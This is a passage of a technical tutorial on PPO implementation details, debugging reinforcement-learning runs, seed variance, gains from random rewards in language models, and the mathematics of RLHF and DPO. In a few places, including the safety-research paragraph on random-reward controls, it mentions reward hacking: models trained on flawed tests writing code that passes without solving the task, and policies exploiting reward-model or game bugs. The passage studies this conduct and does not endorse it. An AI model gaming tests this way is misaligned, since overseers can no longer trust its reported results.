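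After the first of the 16 updates, the policy is no longer quite the one that gathered the data. The program therefore weights each step by the usual off-policy ratio, the action's current probability divided by its old one. PPO maximises the average of

min(ratio × Â, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â)

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε at 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

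| Ratio | Advantage | Without clip | With clip | Minimum | Effect on the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +2 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | No gradient |
| 1.5 | −2 | −3 | −2.4 | −3 | Gradient lowers its probability |
| 0.5 | +2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | Gradient raises its probability |
| 0.5 | −2 | −1 | −1.6 | −1.6 | No gradient |

In the first row, a good action is already 50% more likely than before. The minimum is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, and a small change in the ratio doesn't change it, so this step no longer affects the policy. In the second row, a *bad* action has become 50% more likely, perhaps because updates for other situations changed the same weights. The minimum is −3, which still depends on the ratio, so the program can correct the error. A learner who clips the ratio but forgets the minimum gets −2.4 and no gradient in this row, so the bad action stays too likely.

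The probability ratio can leave the clip range, because clipping only removes the incentive to push it further out, and gradients from other steps can still do so.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with three seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping with an ε of 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective without a clip averaged −0.39, because one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, pulled the average below zero. Versions with a KL penalty for moving away from the policy that gathered the data scored between 0.62 and 0.74.

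### The critic and the entropy bonus

Each update usually trains the policy and the critic together by reducing one loss:

loss = −clipped objective + c₁ × (V − target)² − c₂ × entropy

The critic's target is the advantage plus the critic's old estimate. In the corridor, this gives targets of 7.89, 8.91 and 10, close to the true values.

Entropy measures how random the policy is. With four equally likely actions it is log 4, or about 1.39, and it falls to 0 when the policy always picks the same action. The entropy bonus rewards the policy for staying somewhat random, so that it keeps trying other actions. OpenAI's settings use c₂ = 0.01 for Atari and 0 for robots. The signs are worth checking, because a plus sign in front of the entropy term in the loss would train the policy to stop exploring.

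### The 37 details

Huang and colleagues sort the details by the kind of task that needs them.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 13 | Parallel environments, GAE, shuffled minibatches, the clip, a limit on gradient size |
| Atari | 9 | Small grey images, four frames at a time, reward reduced to its sign |
| Robotics | 9 | A normal distribution for each motor, rescaled observations and rewards |
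| Recurrent networks | 5 | Clearing the network's memory when a game ends |
| Action space | 1 | Multiplying the probabilities of several buttons pressed together |

The two common mistakes involve the first and sixth core details. The third detail is a constant, also called epsilon, in Adam, the optimiser that turns gradients into weight changes. It keeps Adam from dividing by a number close to zero. The 2017 paper doesn't mention it, so a learner could follow the paper exactly and miss it. OpenAI's code sets it to 0.00001, and PyTorch's default is a thousand times smaller. For a weight whose gradient stays around 0.00001, OpenAI's setting roughly halves the step compared with PyTorch's default.

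One of the Atari details changes what the agent learns to do. The program replaces every positive reward with +1 and every negative reward with −1, so that the same learning rate suits many games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each brick is worth from 1 to 7 points, but the agent gets +1 for any of them. It is therefore trained on the number of bricks it knocks out, while its published score counts points. The two match well enough in Breakout, but the difference is relevant to anyone who studies reward hacking.

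Huang and colleagues list what OpenAI's code does, but they don't recommend all of it. The list includes a clip on the critic's loss, although the studies they cite found that it made no difference or did harm. OpenAI's code also treats running out of time as a real ending, unlike Stable-Baselines3. Huang and colleagues copied this flaw to keep their reproduction accurate, but they say that the code should treat the two differently.

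### Three scores on Breakout

OpenAI revised its PPO code several times after the paper, and Huang and colleagues compare the Breakout scores of three versions.

| Version of OpenAI's code | Score | Source of the score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | 274.8 | Schulman and colleagues | Average of the last 100 games after 10 million steps, three runs; three passes per batch; clip range shrinks from 0.1 to 0 |
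| October 2018 | 114.26 | OpenAI's published benchmark | Number of runs not listed in the comparison |
| January 2020 | 409.3 ± 31.0 | Huang and colleagues | Three runs; four passes per batch; clip range stays at 0.1 |

The best score is more than three and a half times the worst, though all three versions were called PPO. Differences in code may not explain the whole gap, because different people produced the three scores, and at least the first and last come from different settings. The gap is also unusually wide on this game. On Pong, the 2017 and 2020 versions score almost the same, at 20.7 and 20.59, while the version in between scores 13.68.

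Other libraries provide better evidence that the details matter. Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL both follow the 2020 code closely, and their reported Breakout scores are 398 and about 402, though from only one or two seeds. RLlib, which doesn't follow that code, has a reported score of 201 after more training, yet it has the highest score in the comparison on the game BeamRider. A low Breakout score is therefore a sign that a program differs from OpenAI's, but the program needn't be worse at everything. In *Implementation Matters in Deep RL*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues go further and attribute most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to such details.

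### Probe environments, CartPole, Atari

Breakout takes about four hours to reach 400 points with OpenAI's code, which is far too long to wait for news of a misplaced flag. It makes sense to start with *probe environments*, tiny tasks with a known answer that each test one part of the program. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning* offers ready-made ones, but they take only a few lines to write:

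| Probe | Correct result | Likely fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One step, one action, reward always 1 | Critic estimates 1 | Critic's loss or optimiser |
| One step, reward equals an observation of +1 or −1 | Critic estimates +1 or −1 to match | Observations don't reach the critic properly |
| Two steps, reward of 1 at the end, gamma 0.99 | Critic estimates 0.99, then 1 | Discounting, GAE or end-of-game flags |
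| One step, two actions, only one rewarded | Policy picks the rewarded action | Sign of the advantage, or the policy's loss |
| One step, the observation determines the right action | Policy picks the right one each time | Shuffling has separated actions from their observations |

Each should take seconds. The next stage is CartPole, the pole-balancing task from the Hugging Face course, where an episode lasts up to 500 steps. CleanRL reports an average of 492.4 steps for its own program and 497.5 for OpenAI's, so a program stuck at 200 has a bug or bad settings.

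Some simple tasks make poor tests, though. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* suggests MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. CleanRL and OpenAI's code both score −200 on it, the lowest possible score, in every run, because the car almost never reaches the top by chance and PPO gets no useful reward to learn from. A learner who tests PPO there could spend days looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

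For Atari, Pong is a quick first test, and Huang and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a faithful implementation scores 400 points on Breakout. If the program falls short, they suggest running it alongside a reference version with the same seed and printing the observations, actions and sums of values from both until they differ. Their code is on GitHub, and each file runs with a single command.

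The average return shows that something is wrong but rarely what. A few other quantities narrow it down:

- **The ratio in the first minibatch.** The policy hasn't changed yet, so every ratio must be 1. Anything else means that the program isn't reproducing the probabilities it recorded.
- **Approximate KL divergence between the old and new policy.** Huang and colleagues generally saw it stay below 0.02. Much higher values usually mean that the policy is changing too fast.
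- **The fraction of steps that the clip affects.** If it is always zero, the updates may be too small to achieve much. If it covers most of the batch, they are probably too large.
- **Entropy.** It should start near the log of the number of actions and fall gradually. A sudden drop to zero means the policy has stopped exploring.
- **The critic's loss**, compared with a reference run on the same task.

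OpenAI's code estimates the KL divergence by averaging −log(ratio), which can be negative on a small sample even though the true divergence can't. For a single step with a ratio of 1.5, it gives −0.41. Huang and colleagues point to a less noisy estimator, (ratio − 1) − log(ratio), which is never negative and gives 0.09 for the same step.

PyTorch also recommends watching the agent act. A video can show that the agent earns its score by exploiting a bug in the game, which you couldn't tell from any of the numbers above.

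### The details in a language model

The core of PPO stays the same in language model training. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for an alternative to clipping, still describes standard PPO with the same ratio, clip and GAE. The other details change considerably.

| Details | With a language model as the policy |
|---|---|
| Clip, minibatches, normalized advantages, Adam's settings, learning-rate schedule, gradient limit, logged quantities | Still apply, with different values |
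| Entropy bonus | Optional |
| GAE, the critic's clipped loss, shared or separate networks | Apply only if there is a critic, so not in GRPO |
| Initial weights | The policy starts from a trained model; only the critic's new output layer needs them |
| Parallel environments and fixed segments | A batch of prompts with complete responses |
| The 9 Atari and 9 robotics details | Fall away, though rescaling or clipping the reward can still help |
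| The 5 recurrent details and the action-space detail | Fall away for ordinary transformer models, which choose one token at a time |

Roughly two thirds of the list is about games, robots and older networks. One of the common mistakes, waiting for the whole episode before learning from it, becomes normal practice. This is reasonable because the reward usually arrives only at the end of a response.

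Familiar hyperparameters can also behave differently on long responses. With λ = 0.95 and γ = 1, a TD error contributes only 0.6% of its size (0.95¹⁰⁰) to the advantage estimate a hundred tokens earlier. If the only reward comes at the end of a 1,000-token response, almost none of it reaches the first tokens directly, so their advantage estimates depend almost entirely on the critic. With λ = 1, the reward reaches every token in full.

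The check for a ratio of 1 becomes more important, because many set-ups generate text with one program and train with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Learners can also test the rest in stages. AgileRL's *LLM Probe Environments* start with a task where the correct answer is always the same digit, then make the digit depend on the prompt, and continue with arithmetic and navigating a space over several turns. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and Von Werra, 2024) does for OpenAI's first RLHF code what Huang's earlier post did for games.

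## Why training runs fail

A PPO program can pass every small test and still learn nothing on a harder task. In supervised learning, a failure like that usually points to a bug. In deep RL, the cause may also be bad settings or bad luck, and the learning curve can look the same in all three cases. Language models start from a much better policy, so they rarely get stuck at zero reward on a sensible task. But they can improve for reasons unrelated to the reward, which is harder to notice than a failure to learn.

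### Bugs, bad settings and bad luck

An RL program learns from data that its own policy produces, so a poor policy also means poor data. For example, a lander that always crashes never produces a soft landing to learn from. Supervised programs avoid this problem because their training examples don't depend on their current weights.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a simulated two-legged robot, HalfCheetah, that learned to move forward while lying on its back. Irpan guesses that it first learned that falling forward earned more reward than standing still, then that a backflip earned slightly more. By then, learning to slide along upside down was easier than learning to get up and run, so the run could have failed this way without a bug.

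Rewards may also be rare. If a robot arm earns a point only after stacking one block on another, it may never earn one through random movements, and every update is then based on rewards of zero. Designers can add smaller rewards for steps along the way, but they risk rewarding the wrong behavior.

Irpan's clearest example is a task with neither problem: balancing a pendulum. The program takes three numbers as input and outputs one, and the reward rises steadily as the pendulum gets closer to upright. After fixing all his bugs, Irpan ran the program ten times with different seeds, and three runs failed. The seed sets the network's starting weights and the random actions it tries, among other things, and changing it was enough to make a run fail.

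With a failure rate like that, one failed run is fairly weak evidence of a bug. Suppose a learner thinks a new program is as likely to be broken as correct, and that a broken one never works. The chance of a bug is then 77% after one failed run and 97% after three with different seeds. Irpan expected to reproduce the algorithm he tested this way in two or three weeks. It took him six, even though one of the paper's authors worked in the same group and could answer questions. He also quotes Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, who needed about six weeks to get a policy-gradient program to work half the time.

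### What seeds and settings did to published results

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The difference between the two average curves was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the published graph shows only one of them, so most splits may well give closer averages. But someone who has done only five runs can't know whether they were typical.

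Five random seeds was a normal number for deep RL papers at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five or fewer, and so did their own paper.

They also changed one setting at a time. These are average scores over five runs on HalfCheetah:

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| PPO with a policy network of two layers, 64 units each | 2,201 |
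| The same with 400 and 300 units | −1,180 |
| The same with 64 units, but a different activation function (ReLU) | 2,971 |
| TRPO with the same small network, in three different public programs | 1,939, 834 and 205 |

A learner who gives PPO a larger network to get a better policy could thus end up with one that runs backwards. The algorithms' ranking also depended on the task. In a comparison of four algorithms on four simulated robots, TRPO came last on HalfCheetah and first on the other three. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't change which policy is best, but DDPG failed to learn on HalfCheetah when the constant was below 0.01. Engstrom and colleagues similarly found that code details explain most of PPO's advantage over TRPO.

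Researchers later looked for better ways to report results from a few noisy runs. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues (2021) recommended the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the runs and averages the rest. If eight runs score 10, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 110 and 500, the ordinary mean is about 134, higher than all but one of the scores, while the interquartile mean is 92.5. When Agarwal and colleagues also accounted for statistical uncertainty, several well-known improvements on a short Atari benchmark disappeared or reversed.

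If one training run in eight produces a model that cheats, the interquartile mean may discard the run that safety researchers most need to look at. It is better to show every run next to the average.

Two years after Irpan's essay, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan described. The advances he lists at the start include methods that need less data and methods that learn from preferences, but none that specifically makes results depend less on the random seed.

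### Rahtz's eight months

In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Matthew Rahtz (2018) describes reproducing the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues on learning rewards from human preferences, a side project he chose to improve his machine learning skills. He expected it to take three months, which he considered pessimistic, but it took about eight. Getting the program to work on a supposedly simple task took four times as long as writing the first version.

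He lost a couple of months to one bug. His program used the observations to train both the policy and the network that predicted rewards, and he had forgotten to rescale them for the reward network. That network still predicted human choices accurately, so the number he would naturally check looked fine. He found the fault almost by accident, when he asked himself why training worked much better with the difference between video frames. He realised that taking the difference removed the background and so partly hid the scaling problem.

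Near the end, he wrote tests for a task in which a dot has to move to the centre of a square, and was surprised that settings that had worked before succeeded only one time in three. From then on, he needed several runs to test any idea. A single run of Pong took about ten hours, which he priced at about $5 on a rented 8-core machine, so three seeds cost $15. The whole project cost about $850, on top of 1,500 hours of free computing on his university's machines.

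Rahtz was used to trying the first fix that came to mind. With ten-hour runs, he could easily lose a week that way, and he made faster progress once he spent up to an hour working out possible causes before starting a run. He also kept a log of what he wanted to learn from each run, and tried to predict how it might fail. He could see whether training was making progress much earlier from the policy's entropy than from the reward.

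Much of this is still good advice, especially Rahtz's warning not to write your own RL algorithm when it is only one part of a larger system. If the system fails, you can't tell which part is at fault. A learner who has just written PPO to understand it should therefore use a maintained library for a first RLHF project. Rahtz had hoped his own project would make him a better researcher, but he felt it had mostly made him a better engineer. For people who want to improve at both, he suggests extending an interesting paper that has clean code. Another self-taught learner reports in *pong from pixels without reading pong from pixels* that Rahtz's post and Achiam's essay were both very useful.

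### What a pretrained policy makes easier

Irpan suggested in 2018 that RL might work better as a finishing step, after some other method had produced a reasonable policy. Language-model training now works this way. Before RL starts, the model can already write sentences, follow a format and solve some of the problems, so it earns rewards much more often.

If a model solves a problem one time in ten and writes eight responses, there is a 57% chance that at least one is correct, and the update can make that response more likely. If the model solves the problem one time in 10,000, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight contains a correct response, and nearly all the computing is wasted.

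Two models with the same score before RL can improve by very different amounts, so the starting policy matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo, a language model whose developers publish copies saved at many points during pretraining. Two of these copies each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same RL with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Very early copies hardly improved at all. If a run stays flat, the program may therefore be working but the model may not be ready for the task. A quick check is to run the same program on a model that others have already trained successfully.

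### Noise in language-model results

Pretraining doesn't remove the noise, and some of it comes from testing. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed that determines which words the model samples. One of the tests, the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

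Hochlehnert and colleagues put the standard deviation between test runs at 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because with 30 independent answers the standard deviation can't exceed about 9 points, and most of the values they list for AIME 2024 are between 2 and 9. Even that much variation is large compared with many published gains. The Open-RS developers had reported strong improvements from RL in three models. Averaged over ten test runs, these models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from.

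Most other models built by RL on that starting model didn't improve significantly either, though one, DeepScaleR, reached 37.0%. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, which may have left less for RL to add. Gains were clearer in models without such training. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, rose from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. RL therefore worked on language models of this size, but a 30-problem test was often too small to show it.

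The computer used also affects results. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the same model's score on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. In training, a small mismatch between the sampling program and the training program compounds over a long response. If the probabilities they assign to each token differ by 0.1%, always in the same direction, a 1,000-token response is 2.7 times as likely under one program as under the other. The data are then off-policy even though the user intended on-policy training, and no error message appears.

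Studying training seeds takes more compute than studying test seeds, because each training seed requires training a new model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a model with 35 billion weights that differed only in the seed. They scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider spread than any change to the data or the recipe produced. In the weakest run, the model left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so some of the gap may come from formatting rather than reasoning.

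The best run can be very misleading. Mao and colleagues trained one copy of OLMo 16 times on a fixed set of responses with random rewards. Accuracy started at 13.5% and reached 80% in the best run, a gain of 66.5 points, but the average gain across all 16 runs was 4.5 points. The other 15 runs therefore gained less than half a point on average.

### Gains from random rewards

A model should learn nothing from random rewards. If a coin toss decides whether a response gets a point, the reward doesn't depend on the response, so the basic policy-gradient update averages zero. Spinning Up uses the same reasoning to justify subtracting a baseline.

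*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen model often reasons by writing code without running it, and that the share of responses containing such code rose from 65% to over 90% during training.

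They attribute the change to the clip that GRPO shares with PPO. With a limit of 20%, the clip removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.8 past 0.96 (a rise of 0.16), or from 0.05 past 0.06 (a rise of only 0.01). Behaviour that is already common therefore has more room to grow, and in the Qwen model a common behaviour happened to help with mathematics.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the clip's effect is too small to act as a learning signal, though it makes the model's responses less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models. Their explanation is that a strong model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards have fewer mistakes to reinforce. Mao and colleagues found that this can't be the full explanation. When they gave two copies of OLMo the same responses and the same random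 rewards, the later copy still gained more on average.

The gains may also come from memorised test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8%. The gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025. But Mao and colleagues saw improvements on newly generated arithmetic problems, which a model can't have memorised.

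A simpler possibility is that the starting score was measured too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores reported in seven popular papers on RL for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised test results. Most of the papers understated the model's score before training, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the original did when tested properly. Part of the apparent gain may come from learning to write answers in the form the test program expects. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) likewise found that Qwen's base models scored much lower when the prompt used the official chat format.

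One of Mao and colleagues' experiments makes the format explanation more plausible, at least for some models. They replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to show reasoning and give a final answer on its own line. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23% on any test. The training included no real questions or meaningful rewards, so the model must already have had most of the ability it later showed.

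*Checking the Checkers* calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are compatible, and their relative importance may differ between models. Whichever explanations hold, a beginner can't treat a rising test score as proof that the reward taught the model anything.

### Seeds, baselines and a random-reward control

In a game, a broken reward usually produces a poor policy, so a newcomer can tell that something is wrong. A language model may improve even when its reward is broken, so a useful experiment needs comparisons that could reveal a false success as well as a false failure.

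| Comparison | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The starting model with a good prompt and enough room to answer, tested at least ten times on small benchmarks | Training only taught the answer format |
| The same training with several seeds | One lucky or unlucky run |
| The same training with random rewards | Any training of this kind would have raised the score |
| A model from another family | The effect depends on one model's pretraining |
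| A benchmark newer than the model | The model had memorised the questions |

The random reward should be given about as often as the real one, so that the updates are of similar size. Training with the random reward should also be repeated with several seeds. If Mao and colleagues had done only one run, they could have concluded that random rewards do almost nothing or that they are a remarkable discovery, depending on the seed.

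A control run with random rewards is particularly helpful in safety research. Suppose a model trained on flawed software tests starts writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. If this happens equally often with random rewards, the flaw in the tests may not be the cause. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) uses a related design to study tests that accept some wrong programs. Its two sets of runs have the same tasks, seeds and computing budget, but differ in the tests that provide the reward. Zhang also registered the plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards.

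*Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises saving enough information to rerun every seed, but warns that reruns on a GPU may still differ slightly. Testing three seeds with the real reward and three with a random one already takes six training runs. A learner who can't do that many should use a smaller model or an easier task, because one large run without a control would be very hard to interpret.

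## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF uses the policy gradient from the older primers almost unchanged. The reward model and the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point are new, and the critic has become optional.

### From Atari to summaries

The method started in the primers' own world. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it or demonstrate it. Having people score every step would cost too much, because deep RL can need thousands of hours of play. They therefore trained a second network to predict human judgements and used its predictions as the reward. Three processes ran at the same time:

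1. The policy played, and a standard algorithm updated it to earn more predicted reward. This was A2C for Atari games and TRPO for simulated robots.
2. The program picked pairs of clips from the recorded play, each one or two seconds long, and a person chose the better clip, declared a tie or skipped the pair.
3. Supervised learning adjusted the reward network to fit all the choices so far.

With 700 human comparisons of short clips, agents trained by Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary RL on eight robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more uneven, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. The researchers also taught a one-legged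 robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. They gave that feedback themselves, so the result doesn't show what an untrained person could teach.

When the program collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward network had seen only clips from early, clumsy policies, so it had learned only part of what makes good play. Behaviour cloning has a similar problem when a policy reaches situations the expert never faced.

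Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) extended the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They needed only 5,000 comparisons to train a model to continue passages in a chosen style. They used 60,000 to train models to summarize, and these learned to copy whole sentences from the source while skipping its opening remarks. Labellers liked the summaries, but the researchers suspected that the labellers were judging by simple rules of thumb that the models had learned to satisfy.

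### Turning choices into a reward

A reward model gives each response a score r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses get the same reward score, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first. If the first scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

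Training reduces −log P for the choices people made. If the model scores A one point above B and the person prefers A, the loss is 0.31. If the person prefers B, the loss is 1.31, and the update moves the scores closer together or reverses them. This is ordinary supervised learning and involves no policy or return.

Only differences between scores matter, because adding 5 to every score leaves every prediction the same. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. Labellers also usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so the data give little evidence about whether a good poem should score higher than a good recipe.

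The formula also predicts near certainty when the gap is large, although people misread or misclick even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random, which keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%. The standard loss for language models doesn't include this assumption, so one careless label on an obvious pair can change the scores a lot.

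### The KL penalty and the best policy

RLHF for a language model usually has three stages. Engineers first fine-tune the model on human-written responses, which is behaviour cloning. They then train a reward model, often starting from a copy of the fine-tuned model with an added layer that outputs a single number. In the last stage, RL changes the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

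Here x is a prompt, y is a response from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. The KL term is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's responses, so a program can subtract β times this logarithm from each response's score. PPO's clip compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty always compares it with π_ref.

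*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy might write the same high-scoring answer every time.

This objective has an exact solution:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response y, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective for a single prompt can be written in terms of π\* as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π = π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best policy.

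Suppose only two responses are possible. The reference model writes the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, the second response's weight is 0.1 × e², or about 0.74, and the first's is still 0.9, so the second response's probability rises to 0.74 / 1.64, or about 0.45. With β at 0.1, the second response's weight is 0.1 × e¹⁰, or about 2,200, and its probability rises above 0.999.

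The policy stops at 0.45 in the first case because going further would increase the KL penalty by more than it increases the average reward. Always writing the second response would raise the average reward to 1, but the KL divergence would be log 10, or 2.3, and the objective would fall to 1 − 0.5 × 2.3 = −0.15. Leaving the reference model unchanged gives an objective of 0.10, and the optimum gives 0.25.

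An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that picks a single action in each situation. But with a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps some randomness, and β determines how much. Changing β changes the training objective, whereas changing PPO's clip changes only the method of optimizing it. Rare responses also stay rare unless β is small. If the reference model writes a response once in a million times and its reward is 1 point higher than the others', the optimal policy with β = 0.5 writes it about seven times in a million.

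The known solution can't be computed directly because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ possible responses of 50 tokens. RL training approaches the same policy by sampling responses instead.

### The textbook's terms in a language model

What the textbook's terms refer to depends on whether the action is a single token or, in the bandit view, the whole response.

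| Textbook term | Lunar lander | Each token is an action | The response is one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Position, speed, angle | Prompt and text so far | Prompt |
| Action | Fire an engine or do nothing | Next token | Complete response |
| Transition | Physics | Add the token to the text | None; the episode ends |
| Reward | Points at every step | KL penalty at every token, reward model's score at the last | Score minus the total KL penalty |
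| Discount | Usually just below 1 | 1 | Nothing to discount |
| Episode | One flight | One response | One choice |

In a language model, the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state, so the Bellman equation doesn't need to average over possible next states. The value of adding a token is its reward plus the value of the longer text. The program can also return to any state by reloading the text, which a robot usually can't do, so it is easy to sample several responses to one prompt.

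Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains why nearly all RLHF programs set the discount factor, gamma, to 1. The reward model judges the response as a whole, so there is no good reason to give its early tokens less credit. With gamma at 0.99, the first token of a 500-token response would get less than 1% of the final score. A discount would also encourage short responses whenever scores are positive, because the reward would arrive sooner.

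### Credit for a token or for the whole response

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the program adjusts the same token probabilities under both views. The views differ in how much weight each token gets.

In a simple example with no KL penalty, a response has a good opening, a false claim and a polite ending. The critic predicts a score of 0.5 from the prompt, 0.8 after the opening and 0.2 after the false claim. The reward model then gives the full response 0.3.

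| Part of the response | Weight from the critic's TD errors | Weight with one action and a baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Good opening | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| False claim | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Polite ending | +0.1 | −0.2 |

The TD errors add up to −0.2, but most of the penalty falls on the false claim. In the bandit view, every token gets −0.2, so the good opening becomes less likely too. Over many responses this averages out, because good openings also appear in responses that score well, so the bandit view gives a signal that is noisier but not wrong on average. The critic's more precise per-token signal helps only if its value estimate drops at the false claim. If its estimates are wrong, training will penalize the wrong words.

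Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested how much the advantage estimate should rely on the critic by training a 7-billion-weight Llama model with PPO at different values of λ. Reward rose as the estimate relied less on the critic, and was highest at λ = 1. They argue that a fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its updates are less noisy than those of a game-playing network that starts from random weights. Reducing the noise further therefore isn't worth the errors that a critic introduces.

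### Dropping the critic

RLHF with PPO typically keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. If each has 7 billion weights stored at two bytes per weight, together they take up 56 gigabytes. The policy and the critic also need memory for gradients and the optimiser's running averages, because both are being trained.

Ahmadian and colleagues also found that PPO's clip affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and that removing it did no harm. They proposed going back to basic REINFORCE and treating each response as one action. Their preferred version, leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO), gives each of k responses to a prompt this advantage:

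A_i = R_i − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1)

If four responses earn rewards of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the baseline for the first is (2 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1.33 and its advantage is 2.67. The other advantages are 0, −1.33 and −1.33. Leaving out a response's own reward means its baseline doesn't depend on the action being judged, as Achiam's lemma requires. In practice, this omission makes little difference. Lambert shows that subtracting the average of all four rewards, as GRPO does before it rescales, gives the same advantages multiplied by a constant, here 3/4.

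Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogue. GPT-4 judged how often each model's response was better than a reference response:

| Method | Trains a critic | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | No | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | No | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
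| Policy gradient for each token | Yes | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | Yes | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Direct preference optimization | No | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO beat PPO on all three, but the size of the gap may be misleading. In the last column, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, and the four RL methods rank in the same order by length as by win rate. Some of the difference could come from the judge's bias toward longer answers or from poor settings in the PPO run. Ahmadian and colleagues didn't check the results with human judges or study what happens when a policy exploits errors in the reward model. Their evidence shows that RLHF can work without a critic, but not that PPO is always worse.

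### Direct preference optimization

The last row of the table removes the RL loop altogether. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

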